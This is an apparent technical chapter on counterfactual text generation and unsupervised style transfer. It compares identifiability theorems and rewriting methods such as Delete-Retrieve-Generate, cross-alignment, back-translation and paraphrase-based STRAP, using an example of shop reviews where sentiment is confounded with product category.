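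The theorem relies mainly on its sparsity condition. In the topic example, one pair that maps a boot review to a boot review still leaves 3! = 6 possible mappings, and narrowing these to one requires pairs from three topics. The theorem also assumes that a one-to-one map can turn the first collection into the second, which fails if the two contain their categories in different proportions. Shrestha and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, images and single-cell measurements, and it is unclear how well the sparsity condition would suit sentences.

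### Identifying style by its sparser influence

Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, use a weaker kind of sparsity that they designed with language in mind. Their model, MATTE, needs neither pairs nor sentiment labels during training. It assumes that text arises as follows:

c ~ p(c | u),  s ~ p(s | c, u),  x = g(c, s)

Here u is the domain (such as film or restaurant reviews), c is the content, s is the style, and x is the text as a long vector of numbers. Style depends on content. For example, people praise a meal as "tasty" but a film as "thrilling". Yan and colleagues therefore write s = g_s(s̃; c, u), where s̃ is the part of the style independent of the content.

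To rewrite a sentence, MATTE infers its content c and style s, uses them to recover s̃, replaces s̃ with a value typical of the requested sentiment, and recomputes s for the same content. These steps resemble Pearl's abduction, action and prediction. Given "This guy is an awful actor", MATTE produced "This guy is an amazing actor!", while an earlier model in which style did not depend on content produced "The guy is very flavorful".

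The 60% bound doesn't apply to this design. MATTE has to reproduce the whole pool of reviews, and no part of its training requires rewritten negative reviews to have the same categories as positive ones. What it needs instead is a way to tell content from style without labels. For this, Yan and colleagues look at how many coordinates of the text each hidden variable influences. Call this set of coordinates the variable's footprint:

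F(z_j) = {i : ∂x_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for at least one value of z}, where z = (c, s).

The first theorem rests on three assumptions.

1. The function g is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth. The text therefore determines c and s completely.
2. The influences vary enough. For each text coordinate i, let L_i be the set of hidden variables that influence it. The gradients of x_i at |L_i| suitable values of z must span the whole space ℝ^(L_i), which excludes cases where two influences always move together. A technical condition links these gradients to the learned model: for some matrix T with the same pattern of non-zero entries as J_g⁻¹J_ĝ, the i-th row of J_g(z)T may be non-zero only where hidden variables in the learned model influence x_i. (J_g and J_ĝ are the matrices of derivatives of the true and learned functions.)
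3. Style is relatively sparse: |F(c_j)| > |F(s_k)| for every content variable c_j and every style variable s_k.

Theorem 1 covers models that follow the same generating process, have the right number of content and style variables, and reproduce the distribution of text exactly. Among these, the model whose style variables have the smallest total footprint, Σ|F(ŝ_k)|, learns content that is an invertible function of the true content, ĉ = h_c(c), with no style mixed in. The proof is by contradiction. If a learned style variable depended on a true content variable, its footprint would have to include that content variable's whole footprint. By the third assumption, this is larger than the footprint of any true style variable, so the total could not be the smallest possible.

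The learned style needs one more assumption, that no content footprint contains a style footprint or the reverse:

|F(c_j) ∩ F(s_k)| < min(|F(c_j)|, |F(s_k)|) for every pair.

By Theorem 2, if the model also minimises the total overlap between the learned content and style footprints, then ŝ = h_s(s) for some invertible h_s. The model then recovers both content and style, up to a relabelling that the decoder can undo.

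Yan and colleagues trained MATTE on sentences from four sources and tested it on sentiment. The table compares it with the best other model trained without sentiment labels, and with B-GST, which uses labels. Accuracy is the percentage of outputs that a classifier labels with the requested sentiment. BLEU here measures overlap with the original sentence, and the G-score combines accuracy and BLEU.

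| Source | MATTE accuracy | MATTE BLEU | MATTE G-score | Best other label-free G-score | B-GST accuracy | B-GST G-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 32.4 | 45.1 | 25.9 | 20.0 | 36.2 | 32.1 |
| Yelp | 34.3 | 50.1 | 26.3 | 21.2 | 82.0 | 35.4 |
| Amazon | 34.5 | 52.3 | 35.7 | 30.1 | 60.5 | 47.7 |
| Yahoo | 38.5 | 42.4 | 29.0 | 20.3 | 84.3 | 38.7 |

MATTE had the best G-score of the label-free models on every source, but it changed the sentiment only about a third of the time. Human judges gave it 1.99 out of 5 for reversing sentiment and 2.91 for preserving meaning. The pretrained model Optimus scored 1.41 and 3.79, largely because it changed less. The judges still ranked MATTE best, or joint best, 58.5% of the time, compared with 41% for Optimus.

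Adding the theorems' components one at a time gave roughly the predicted pattern. On Yelp, penalising the style footprint raised BLEU from 49.0 to 56.3 and lowered accuracy from 22.1% to 13.2%. Adding the overlap penalty as well raised accuracy to 33.7% and lowered BLEU to 49.1. Yan and colleagues take the first step as support for Theorem 1, because content survived better. That evidence is ambiguous, because a model that copied more of its input would also gain BLEU and lose accuracy. The second step is more persuasive, because accuracy ended well above its original level while BLEU was almost the same as at the start.

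They also tested directly whether style depends on content, using 1,000 Amazon sentences. Replacing s̃ barely changed the probability the model assigned to the hidden variables, whereas replacing s without regard to content changed it considerably. This supports intervening on s̃, though it can't establish that s̃ contains only sentiment.

### Whether the sparse part is the chosen signal

These theorems treat whatever affects less of the text as style, whereas the shop chose sentiment because it is a spurious signal. Both criteria select sentiment in the "Terrible boots" review, where one word carries it. But "size 9" also affects very little of that review, and the shop wants to keep it. In a long, angry review, sentiment might affect half the sentences while the shoe size still affects only one number. The third assumption covers every pair of content and style variables, so a single such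 detail violates it. Yan and colleagues describe style as supplementary detail connected to the main topic, and much of what makes a review helpful would fit that description.

Other signals fit less well because they can affect more of the text. Formality and dialect can affect almost every word, and length affects how much text there is. If such a signal has a larger footprint than the topic, the guarantee no longer applies, and minimising the style footprint may well push the signal into "content". Yan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for images, where style can influence most pixels.

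Footprints are also hard to determine in ordinary sentences. A coordinate belongs to a variable's footprint if the variable affects it for at least one value of z. A word of praise can appear almost anywhere in a sentence, so sentiment may affect nearly every coordinate. Yan and colleagues reply that each word takes up many coordinates, and that content probably influences more of them than style does. This is plausible, but they did not measure how many coordinates each one influences.

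Even when sentiment is sparse, s may contain other attributes too. Yan and colleagues found that the same trained model's style variables also separate past from present tense. Theorem 2 recovers the style variables only as a block, so it can't be used to identify which of them is sentiment. To choose the direction of change, they average s̃ over 100 sentences labelled positive, or 100 labelled negative, and replace the original value with that average. This would also overwrite tense and anything else in the block, and it would import any other sparse attribute common among the 100 sentences. The user therefore chooses the signal through those labelled sentences, in a later step that the theorems don't cover.

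### One review, several counterfactuals

Assumption 1 has a further consequence. If g is invertible, each text has exactly one content and one style, and hence one counterfactual for each requested value. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, consider what happens when a text is compatible with more than one state of mind. They also use the helpfulness of reviews as their example. Half of the reviewers like the product and half dislike it, and their tone depends on what kind of person they are:

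| Reviewer | Share | Tone if they like it | Tone if they dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 90% | positive | negative |
| Sarcastic | 10% | neutral | positive |

The chance that a reviewer is straightforward and likes the product is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the chance that a reviewer is sarcastic and dislikes it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Both write positive reviews, so the writer of a positive review is straightforward with probability 0.45/0.50 = 90%. A straightforward reviewer would have written a negative review if they had disliked the product. In the other 10% of cases, the reviewer is sarcastic and would have written a neutral review if they had liked it. A counterfactually invariant classifier has to give the positive, negative and neutral versions the same score.

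Most rewriters would treat the positive tone as a sign that the reviewer liked the product, and generate only the negative version. Mouli and colleagues call any such system, including a human annotator, a "context-guessing machine". Formally, it picks the likeliest value of the signal Z given the text,

z*(x) = argmax_z P(Z = z | X = x),

and draws its counterfactual from P(X(z) | X = x, Z = z*(x)) instead of P(X(z) | X = x). A classifier trained on the resulting pairs learns to score positive and negative versions alike, but its score for the neutral version could be anything.

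This failure occurs only when the training data contains no neutral reviews. If neutral reviews are present and also go through the rewriter, each one must come from a sarcastic reviewer who liked the product, so its counterfactual has a positive tone. That pair adds the missing link between neutral and positive tone, which restores invariance.

In a numerical example from their proof, guessing the context fails even without such a gap. Let X = Z + 2U, where Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. X can then be −3, −1, 1 or 3. The value X = 1 can arise from Z = 1 and U = 0, or from Z = −1 and U = 1, and the second is twice as likely. A context-guessing machine picks the second, changes Z to 1, and so pairs 1 with 3. By the same reasoning, it pairs −1 with −3. But if U was 0, the counterfactual of 1 is −1. Full invariance links all four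 values and so requires the same score for all of them, whereas the guessed pairs allow one score for {1, 3} and another for {−1, −3}.

Mouli and colleagues prove that, in general, a representation trained on guessed counterfactuals is not counterfactually invariant. They first show that guessing never produces a counterfactual outside the full set, so it can't impose too much invariance. The numerical example then shows that it can impose too little. The qualifier "in general" is needed because guessing does no harm when the text makes the reviewer's sentiment certain.

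Their remedy is to cover every likely context. A rewriter could sample Z from P(Z | X = x) and generate a counterfactual for the sampled value, or the shop could suggest each plausible context to a human annotator. From 1,000 positive-sounding reviews, sampling would produce about 900 negative versions and 100 neutral ones.

The same change affects measurement. Suppose the classifier scores the positive version 0.80, the negative version 0.45 and the neutral version 0.70. For a straightforward reviewer, liking the product raises the score by 0.35. For a sarcastic reviewer, who writes the neutral version when they like the product and the positive-sounding one when they dislike it, liking the product lowers the score by 0.10. Weighting these effects by the probability of each context gives an average of 0.9 × 0.35 − 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.305. A shop that always guessed the more likely context would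 report 0.35.

Star ratings could help the shop estimate P(Z | X), since a glowing review with one star is probably sarcastic. They would not show what that reviewer would have written if they had liked the product. In this example, the proportions happen to determine the answer. Reviewers who dislike the product write 90% negative and 10% positive reviews, and those who like it write 90% positive and 10% neutral ones, so only a single one-to-one mapping between tones fits. If half of all reviewers were sarcastic, two mappings would fit equally well.

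## Training a rewriter on unpaired text

Unpaired text is rarely enough to determine one correct rewriter, so the shop's results depend heavily on how it builds and trains one. Most work from about 2017 to 2023 used one of three designs. Word editors delete the phrases that mark the old attribute value and insert phrases that mark the new one. Code-based rewriters turn a text into numbers that stand for its content, then write a new text from those numbers and the requested value. Back-translation trains a model to rewrite a text and then recover the original from the rewrite. The shop could now use a large language model instead, but the older designs make it easy to see where the definition of the signal enters.

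Suppose each design has to rewrite this review as positive: "Terrible boots. Wore them for two weeks, mostly in the rain, in my usual size 9." As before, the shop's negative reviews are mostly about shoes and its positive ones mostly about books. The rewrites below are invented to illustrate the mechanisms.

### Deleting and replacing marked phrases

In "The chicken was delicious", only "delicious" has to change to reverse the sentiment, and the other words show that "bland" would fit the gap but "rude" would not. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, built a rewriter on this observation. It finds the phrases to delete by counting. The *salience* of a phrase u for an attribute value v is

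s(u, v) = (count of u in texts with value v + λ) / (count of u in all other texts + λ).

The constant λ, which they set to 1, keeps the ratio finite when a phrase never appears in the other texts. Any phrase of up to four words whose salience exceeds a threshold γ counts as a marker of v. They used γ = 15 for Yelp reviews and 5.5 for Amazon reviews. Here are some invented counts for the shop:

| Phrase | In negative reviews | In positive reviews | Salience for "negative" |
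|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 599 | 29 | 600/30 = 20 |
| boots | 899 | 44 | 900/45 = 20 |
| wore them | 159 | 9 | 160/10 = 16 |
| size 9 | 89 | 2 | 90/3 = 30 |
| in the rain | 35 | 5 | 36/6 = 6 |
| two weeks | 299 | 249 | 300/250 = 1.2 |

With γ = 15, the method deletes "terrible", but also "boots", "wore them" and "size 9". It treats what remains, "for two weeks, mostly in the rain, in my usual", as the content. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because "terrible" and "boots" have the same salience and "size 9" has a higher one. Salience measures how well a phrase distinguishes the two collections, and in the shop's data, product words do that just as well as sentiment words do.

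The method then searches the positive collection for a sentence with similar content. It might find "Wonderful novel. Read it over two weeks, mostly in the evenings", with the markers "wonderful", "novel" and "read it". The simplest version of the method fills the gaps with these markers from left to right and leaves any spare gap empty, which gives "Wonderful novel. Read it for two weeks, mostly in the rain, in my usual." This has the right sentiment, but it describes a book instead of boots.

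Better versions use a neural network to write the final sentence. No correct positive version exists to train on, so the network learns to reconstruct each training sentence x from its own remains, by maximising

Σ log p(x | c(x, v), v),

where c(x, v) is the sentence without its markers. To rewrite a text, the shop supplies the opposite value of v. One version also gives the network the retrieved markers. In training, the markers come from the sentence itself and fit its remains perfectly, so the network could learn merely to stitch the two together. Li and colleagues therefore replaced each marker, with probability 0.1, by a similar one, such as "very rude" for "was very rude".

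Crowdworkers rated the outputs for grammar, content and sentiment, and a rewrite succeeded if it scored at least 4 out of 5 on all three. The version with retrieved markers succeeded on 29% of sentences from both Yelp and Amazon, while rewrites by people succeeded on 75% for Yelp and 44% for Amazon. Given a Yelp complaint about "really slow and lazy service", the version without retrieved markers produced "great and quick service", and the version with them produced "we got very nice place to sit down and we got some service".

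People who reversed the sentiment of the same Yelp sentences changed 72% of the words the method marked as sentiment and kept 61% of the words it treated as content (ignoring function words). Many of the disagreements were harmless, such as dropping "whole" from "whole experience" or turning "don't like" into "like". These results are fairly good evidence that sentiment in short reviews depends on a few phrases.

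Milder imbalances between the collections do less damage because product words then stay below the threshold. In the Amazon data, some kinds of product attracted mostly praise or mostly complaints, but the method still produced negative reviews of products that people usually praised. An attribute classifier often mislabelled these reviews, probably because it had learned to use the product as a clue to the sentiment. It detected the requested sentiment in only 48.0% of outputs from the version with retrieval, compared with 74.1% for cross-alignment, although human raters scored the retrieval version higher for sentiment (3.4 against 2.9 out of 5).

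The salience formula uses raw counts, so its results depend on the size of the collections. The Yelp data has about 270,000 positive sentences and 180,000 negative ones. Ignoring λ, a phrase must be about 10 times as frequent per sentence in positive text to count as a positive marker, but 22.5 times as frequent in negative text to count as a negative one. The formula also produces a readable list of markers, so the shop could compare the list with its catalogue and strike out "boots" and "size 9" before deleting anything. This is harder with the other two designs.

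*Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer* (2019) replaces the counts with a BERT classifier and deletes the words that contribute most to its prediction. The classifier takes context into account, but if it were trained on the shop's reviews, it could still rely on "boots", as the counts do.

### Adding markers and masking categories

Deletion can't help when no words mark the original attribute value. "Send me the data" isn't polite, but it contains no impolite words to delete. *Politeness Transfer* (Madaan, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the task between a tagger, which marks where new phrases should go, and a generator, which writes them. The tagger replaces existing markers with tags for sentiment transfer, but only adds tags for politeness transfer.

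The politeness tagger is trained on polite sentences with the polite phrases removed. "Could you please send me the data" becomes "send me the data", and the tagger learns where a phrase is missing. The generator separately learns to fill the tags. Both models therefore have correct outputs to learn from without anyone writing sentence pairs.

The polite phrases come from another ratio, a phrase's average tf-idf score in the polite collection divided by its average in the other collection. (Tf-idf gives more weight to phrases that are frequent in a sentence but rare overall.) Averaging removes the dependence on collection size, but product words can still score highly. Madaan and colleagues criticise the earlier method for often deleting content words. This could happen with their own data, emails from the energy company Enron. The most frequent words in the least polite emails were mostly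 content words, so a method that deleted them as "markers of impoliteness" would have deleted what the emails were about.

Inserting phrases is attractive for counterfactuals because it can keep all the original words. But it also makes the text longer, so a test of politeness built this way partly tests length.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2022), in *DoCoGen*, set out to produce counterfactuals, but with the roles reversed. Their rewriter changes the domain of a text, such as kitchen products or airlines, and keeps the task label, such as negative sentiment. It first scores how strongly each word w belongs to a domain D:

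ρ(w, D) = P(D | w) · (1 − H(D | w) / log N).

P(D | w) is the probability that a text containing w comes from D, if all N domains are equally common. H is the entropy of these probabilities, which is highest when the word is spread evenly over the domains. To move a text from D to D′, the method masks every word for which

m(w, D, D′) = ρ(w, D) − ρ(w, D′)

exceeds a threshold, 0.08 in the paper's illustration. It then does the same for phrases of two and three words. Subtracting ρ(w, D′) protects words that also suit the new domain.

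A language model called T5 then fills the gaps. It also receives an "orientation vector", a list of numbers that represents the desired domain. T5 learns these numbers during training, as it reconstructs each text from its masked version and a vector for the text's own domain. To produce a counterfactual, the user supplies a vector for another domain. A filter discards outputs that a domain classifier assigns to the wrong domain, that have fewer than four words, or that share less than 25% of their words with the original.

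In one example, a review of a knife with a "slightly bent" blade became a review of an iPod that was "slightly flimsy". The rewrite kept a complaint that suits the new product, but it changed "solid" to "very easy to use". Five people rated 60 outputs made from 20 reviews. They judged that 93% were in the requested domain and 80% had the intended sentiment. They agreed with the original reviews' sentiment labels only 88% of the time, so rewriting perhaps lowered agreement by 8 points, though the sample is small.

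The shop could use such a system to test whether its classifier depends on product category, but the correlation between category and sentiment would cause problems here too. Suppose the only two domains are shoes and books. If "boots" has a 95% probability of coming from a shoe review, its masking score is 0.64, and the method rightly masks it. If "terrible" were equally common in both domains, its score would be 0. But if the shoe reviews are mostly negative, "terrible" might have an 80% probability of coming from one. Its score would then be 0.17, so the method would mask it as a shoe word, and T5 might well replace it with praise.

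Word editing suits signals carried by particular words, such as sentiment, politeness markers and product terms. It preserves text the scores don't flag, often word for word. It works less well for signals spread through a sentence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that content and attribute can't always be separated at phrase boundaries, and cite research on formality as an example.

### Separate codes for content and attribute

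A sentence with its markers removed can be thought of as a code for the content, made of words. The code can also be a list of numbers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer with Deep Generative Models*, put both designs into one formula:

p(x′ | x, y′) = ∫ p(c | x) p(x′ | c, y′) dc.

An encoder extracts a numerical content code c from the text x, and a decoder writes the new text x′ from c and the requested attribute value y′. This method needs no list of markers, so the decoder can change the whole sentence. It is difficult to get all the content into c while keeping the old attribute out.

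Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, used two codes, which they call z and c. Here c is the attribute (for example, "positive"), and z stands for everything else. Training combines three losses:

L_VAE = KL(q_E(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − E[log p_G(x | z, c)]

L_c = −E[log q_D(c | G(z, c))]

L_z = −E[log q_E(z | G(z, c))]

L_VAE is the loss of a variational autoencoder. Its first term keeps the codes that the encoder E produces close to a standard normal distribution p(z), so that even a random z yields a plausible sentence. Its second term rewards the generator G for reconstructing x from those codes. L_c rewards sentences that the classifier D identifies as having the requested attribute. L_z rewards sentences from which the encoder can recover the original z. The total loss is L_VAE + λ_c L_c + λ_z L_z, with both weights set to 0.1.

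L_z matters for counterfactuals because without it the generator can change other attributes whenever c changes. With L_z, one pair of sentences generated from the same z was "the film is strictly routine" and "the film is full of imagination", while a pair generated without it was "the acting is bad" and "the movie is so much fun". These are selected samples, and some pairs failed even with L_z. For example, changing the sentiment of a sentence about a "horrible actor" produced "he 's a better actor than a standup". L_z also preserves only what z contains. If the encoder leaves the shoe size out of z, the generator can change it without increasing L_z.

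In this design, the signal comes from D, which doesn't have to learn from the reviews being rewritten. Hu and colleagues trained one version of D on 2,700 words with sentiment labels. The generated sentences had the requested sentiment 70.1% of the time, compared with 85.1% when D learned from 2,837 labelled sentences. The word list gave less accurate results, but it contains no information about whether books get better reviews than boots. D also learns from the generator's own sentences, so it could still pick up some of the correlation between product and sentiment.

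#### Aligning the two collections

The cross-alignment method of Shen and colleagues has an encoder E, which computes a code z = E(x, y) from a text and its style, and a generator G, which writes a text from a style and a code. The first loss again rewards reconstruction:

L_rec = −E[log p_G(x₁ | y₁, E(x₁, y₁))] − E[log p_G(x₂ | y₂, E(x₂, y₂))].

Reconstruction alone would let z keep the old sentiment. In a simpler variant of the method, a second network, the discriminator D, therefore tries to tell from z which collection a text came from:

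L_adv = −E[log D(E(x₁, y₁))] − E[log(1 − D(E(x₂, y₂)))].

In adversarial training, D learns to minimize L_adv while E and G learn to minimize L_rec − λL_adv, so the encoder's loss falls as the discriminator's rises. Full cross-alignment moves the comparison to the generator and uses two discriminators. One compares real negative sentences with positive sentences that the model has rewritten as negative, and the other does the reverse. Both take the generator's internal states as input rather than its words, because choosing a word is a discrete step that gives training no gradient.

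Jiang and colleagues argue that adversarial training aligns the distributions of codes across styles, although researchers often describe it as removing style from the code. The two descriptions agree only if the collections have the same content. In the shop's data, the product is a strong clue to the sentiment, because books usually get praise. To make the discriminator fail, the encoder therefore has to discard the product as well as the sentiment. The generator then receives "positive" and a code without the product, so it will probably write about a book.

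A single fixed-length code also tends to lose details. Li and colleagues found that cross-alignment often produced a common sentence only loosely related to the input. It turned the complaint about slow service into "we went down and we were a good , friendly food". In the boot review, "size 9" and "two weeks" would easily be lost.

#### Sentiment left in the content code

If the encoder has removed the attribute, no classifier can recover it from the code. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* tests this on an adversarial model trained on reviews. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the discriminator, to predict sentiment from the codes. The weight on the adversarial loss controls how strongly the encoder is trained to fool the discriminator.

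| Weight on adversarial loss | Discriminator's accuracy during training | Fresh classifier's accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

At the highest weight, the discriminator barely beat chance, yet the fresh classifier still identified the sentiment 85.2% of the time, compared with 97.7% for a classifier that read the actual text. This may be because the encoder keeps changing during training and only has to change faster than one particular discriminator can adapt. Low discriminator accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a code is free of the attribute.

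Hu and colleagues caution in their survey that this experiment covered only one adversarial model. The result still refutes the assumption that adversarial training removes an attribute whenever the discriminator fails.

For the shop, the same test would be hard to interpret. Suppose 80% of negative reviews are about shoes and 80% of positive reviews are about books. A code that kept the product and erased all opinion would still let a classifier guess the sentiment correctly 80% of the time. A high score could therefore mean the code has kept the sentiment, which is bad, or it has kept the product, which the shop wants.

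#### Adjusting the attribute code

Nangi, Chhaya and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals to Control Latent Disentangled Text Representations for Style Transfer*, split the code into a content part c and a style part s, then edited s alone. They searched for a new style code s′ that minimises

λ(f_t(s′) − p_t)² + L1(s′, s),

where f_t(s′) is a classifier's probability for the desired style, p_t is the probability the user asks for, and L1 is the distance from the original code. Such an edit is "counterfactual" in the sense that it changes a classifier's prediction by changing as little of its input as possible. It involves no causal model of how the review came about.

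The user can request a mild or a strong change by setting p_t, and people ranked the resulting sentences in the intended order about 60% of the time. The outputs kept less of the original as p_t increased, although Nangi and colleagues expected no risk of content loss because c stays fixed. At full strength, "i always have a great dish here to eat" became "i do n't always be having a review to go here". Evidently s contained some of the content, or the decoder could not combine the new s with the old c.

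Code-based rewriters can in principle handle signals that affect the whole sentence, such as tone or tense. Hu and colleagues changed "was" to "is" and "will be" across a sentence after training only on a list of 5,250 words and phrases labelled by tense. But these systems tend to preserve only the general subject, and tests for spurious signals usually need the details preserved too.

### Learning to recover the original

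Instead of trying to erase the old attribute from the code, *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* trains the decoder to overwrite it. The method comes from machine translation, where researchers turn text in one language into another and train a model to translate it back. It combines two losses, summed over the training texts x with attribute value y:

L = −λ_AE Σ log p(x | e(x_c), y) − λ_BT Σ log p(x | e(x̃), y).

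Here e is the encoder and p is the probability that the decoder gives to x. In the first loss, x_c is a damaged copy of x, with some words missing and others out of order. Suppose the damage removes "terrible" from the boot review. The remaining words don't reveal the sentiment, so the decoder learns to use the label "negative" to fill the gap.

In the second loss, x̃ is the model's own rewrite of x with a different attribute value. The boot review goes through two steps:

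1. The model receives the review and the label "positive". It writes "Wonderful boots. Wore them for two weeks, mostly in the rain, in my usual size 9."
2. The model receives this rewrite and the label "negative". Training raises the probability of the original review.

The original text serves as the correct answer for the second step, so the method creates its own training pairs. If the rewrite had dropped "size 9", the second step could not reliably recover the size, so the loss favours rewrites that keep such details. On full Yelp reviews, removing back-translation lowered the overlap with the input from 54.5 to 32.8 BLEU, while the accuracy of the sentiment change fell only from 87% to 86%.

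However, the loss only requires details to be recoverable. A model could change boots to novels when it makes a review positive, and reverse the change when it makes one negative. It would still recover every original perfectly, as with the topic swaps that unpaired text can't rule out. The first loss can push the model toward such swaps. Most negative reviews are about shoes, so when the damage removes "boots", the label "negative" helps the decoder predict the missing word, and the decoder may likewise learn to associate "positive" with books.

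A model can also fail in the opposite way, by copying its input. A model with access to every input word tends to replace words one at a time or change nothing, while one given only a summary changes the sentiment more easily but loses details. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* controls this trade-off by pooling, which merges the codes of neighbouring words, and its best models merged five at a time.

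#### Adding a discriminator

Dai, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transformer*, combined the recovery of the original with an attribute classifier. Their model f(x, s) takes a text x and a style s, and the decoder can refer back to each word of the input. If s is the original style and ŝ the requested one, the losses are

L_self = −log p(x | x, s)

L_cycle = −log p(x | f(x, ŝ), s)

L_style = −log d(ŝ | f(x, ŝ)).

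L_self trains the model to reproduce a text when the requested style is the one the text already has. L_cycle is the back-translation loss. L_style trains the model to produce outputs that a discriminator d assigns to the requested style, while d learns to distinguish real texts from rewrites.

Removing the losses one at a time showed what each one does. Without L_style, the model copied its input, and the share of outputs with the requested sentiment fell from 93.6% to 3.3%. Without L_cycle, that share rose slightly, from 93.6% to 94.2%, but overlap with human rewrites fell from 17.1 to 8.6 BLEU. Without L_self, the model produced a single word whatever the input.

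The full model often made small, sensible edits, such as changing "the worst i have encountered" to "the best i have encountered". But it also changed "everything is fresh and so delicious" to "everything is overcooked and so cold". Both sentences are about food, but the second makes two new factual claims, so the pair can't be used when the facts of a review must stay fixed.

The discriminator follows the data-driven definition of style, so it counts any difference between the two corpora as style. If most positive reviews are about books, replacing "boots" with "novel" makes the discriminator more likely to classify the output as positive. L_cycle penalizes this replacement only if the model can't change "novel" back to "boots".

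#### Treating the missing versions as hidden data

He, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, derived a similar training procedure from a single assumption. They treat the two collections as a paired dataset with half of each pair missing. Each negative review x has an unseen positive partner ȳ, and the model assumes that x came from ȳ. Summing over all possible partners is infeasible, so training maximises a lower bound instead:

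log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | ȳ)] − KL(q(ȳ | x) ‖ p₊(ȳ)).

Here q(ȳ | x) is the rewriter, and p₊ is a language model trained on the positive reviews. The first term is back-translation, since it rewards rewrites from which the model can recover x. The second favours rewrites that resemble real positive reviews. It can be split further:

KL = −H(q) − E_q[log p₊(ȳ)].

H(q) is the entropy of the rewriter's outputs, and rewarding it discourages the model from producing the same few outputs for every input. When He and colleagues left this term out, the model often wrote "I love this place" regardless of the complaint. This version had slightly higher sentiment accuracy than the full model according to an attribute classifier (88.4% against 87.9%), but its outputs overlapped much less with the inputs (31.5 BLEU against 48.4).

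In this formulation, p₊ supplies much of the definition of "positive", and that definition includes the product mix of the positive collection. If books are nine times as common as boots there, a positive boot review starts out one-ninth as likely as a comparable book review. Back-translation can outweigh this for a particular review if the model has learned that boot reviews are rewritten from boot reviews. But if the two collections have different product mixes, a model that fitted both perfectly would still have to change the product category of some reviews.

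### Matching the design to the signal

Dai and colleagues compared their model with earlier systems on the same Yelp test sentences. Accuracy is the share of outputs that an attribute classifier labels with the requested sentiment, and both overlaps are BLEU scores.

| System | Design | Accuracy | Overlap with human rewrite | Overlap with input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, Retrieve, Generate | Word editing | 87.7% | 10.4 | 29.1 |
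| Toward Controlled Generation | Separate codes | 88.8% | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| Cross-alignment | Separate codes | 76.3% | 4.3 | 13.2 |
| Style Transformer (multi-class discriminator) | Back-translation | 87.7% | 20.3 | 54.9 |
| Unchanged input | None | 3.8% | 23.0 | 100 |

Back-translation looks best at keeping the content while changing the sentiment. But the unchanged input overlaps more with the human rewrites than any system's output does, so a system can score well by changing little as well as by rewriting well. The examples also all come from one source of business reviews, so the test can't show what happens when the collections differ in category.

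For sentiment in short reviews, word editing may still be the better choice for the shop. Its errors are easier to find, and protecting product words and sizes from edits would prevent the worst of them. But negative reviews that express the problem through facts, such as "my feet were soaked", need a model that can rewrite the clause.

Back-translation has a clearer advantage for tone and authorship, where many words change at once. He et al. used it to turn Shakespeare's English into modern English, for example "Send thy man away" into "Send your man away". An existing back-translation system rendered the same line as "Send an excellent word", so the method does not guarantee accuracy. On a word-substitution cipher like the one described earlier, their model scored 78.4 BLEU, compared with 50.8 for cross-alignment.

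Word editing is a poor fit for changing sentence structure. Changing a sentence from active to passive voice, for example, reorders words and may involve no distinctive phrase to delete. The other two designs can reorder a sentence, but copying the original order is often easier for them to learn.

None of the three methods handles length very well. Length has no marker words, and a code that contains all the content already carries a lot of information about how long the text should be. In back-translation, a model that shortens a review by cutting padding must later reconstruct that padding from the short version. The loss therefore penalises a good cut, unless the padding is so predictable that the model can restore it from the label alone.

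## Rewriting with paraphrasers and large language models

Rewriters trained on unpaired text have no correct outputs to learn from. A paraphraser can create training pairs by restating each sentence of the target collection in plain words. A second model, the restyler, then learns to turn the plain version back into the original. To rewrite a new text, we strip its style with the same paraphraser and then apply the restyler.

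Suppose the shop suspects that its classifier also favours formal writing. An invented review might go through these stages:

1. **Original:** "Terrible boots lol. Wore em 2 weeks, mostly in the rain, my usual size 9."
2. **Normalised:** "The boots are terrible. I wore them for two weeks, mostly in the rain, in my usual size 9."
3. **Restyled:** "These boots are of very poor quality. I wore them for two weeks, mainly in wet weather, in my customary size 9."

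### Paraphrase and inverse paraphrase

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, built an early version called STRAP. For each sentence x in style j, a paraphraser produces z = f_para(x), and an "inverse paraphraser" f_j learns to recover x from z. A new sentence s then becomes

s′ = f_j(f_para(s)).

Both models are fine-tuned copies of the language model GPT-2. The paraphraser has to change the wording a lot to remove the old style, so Krishna and colleagues trained it on only 75,000 of 50 million pairs. They discarded pairs that shared too many words, had the shared words in much the same order, or differed in meaning.

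If x is about boots, a good paraphrase z is too, so training on these pairs doesn't reward the restyler for turning boots into books, as matching two collections can. The restyler can learn to keep the product even if the shop's formal reviews are mostly about books.

In formality transfer, 41.3% of STRAP's outputs had the right style, kept the meaning and were fluent, compared with 10.0% for He et al.'s back-translation model. A classifier judged style, and people judged meaning and fluency.

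The paraphraser didn't remove all of the style, though. A classifier trained to recognise 11 kinds of text, including tweets, Bible verses and James Joyce, was right 88.9% of the time on original sentences and 42.5% on paraphrases. When Krishna and colleagues retrained it on paraphrases, it reached 65.8%. Some of that accuracy may come from topic rather than style, since Bible verses and tweets are about different things.

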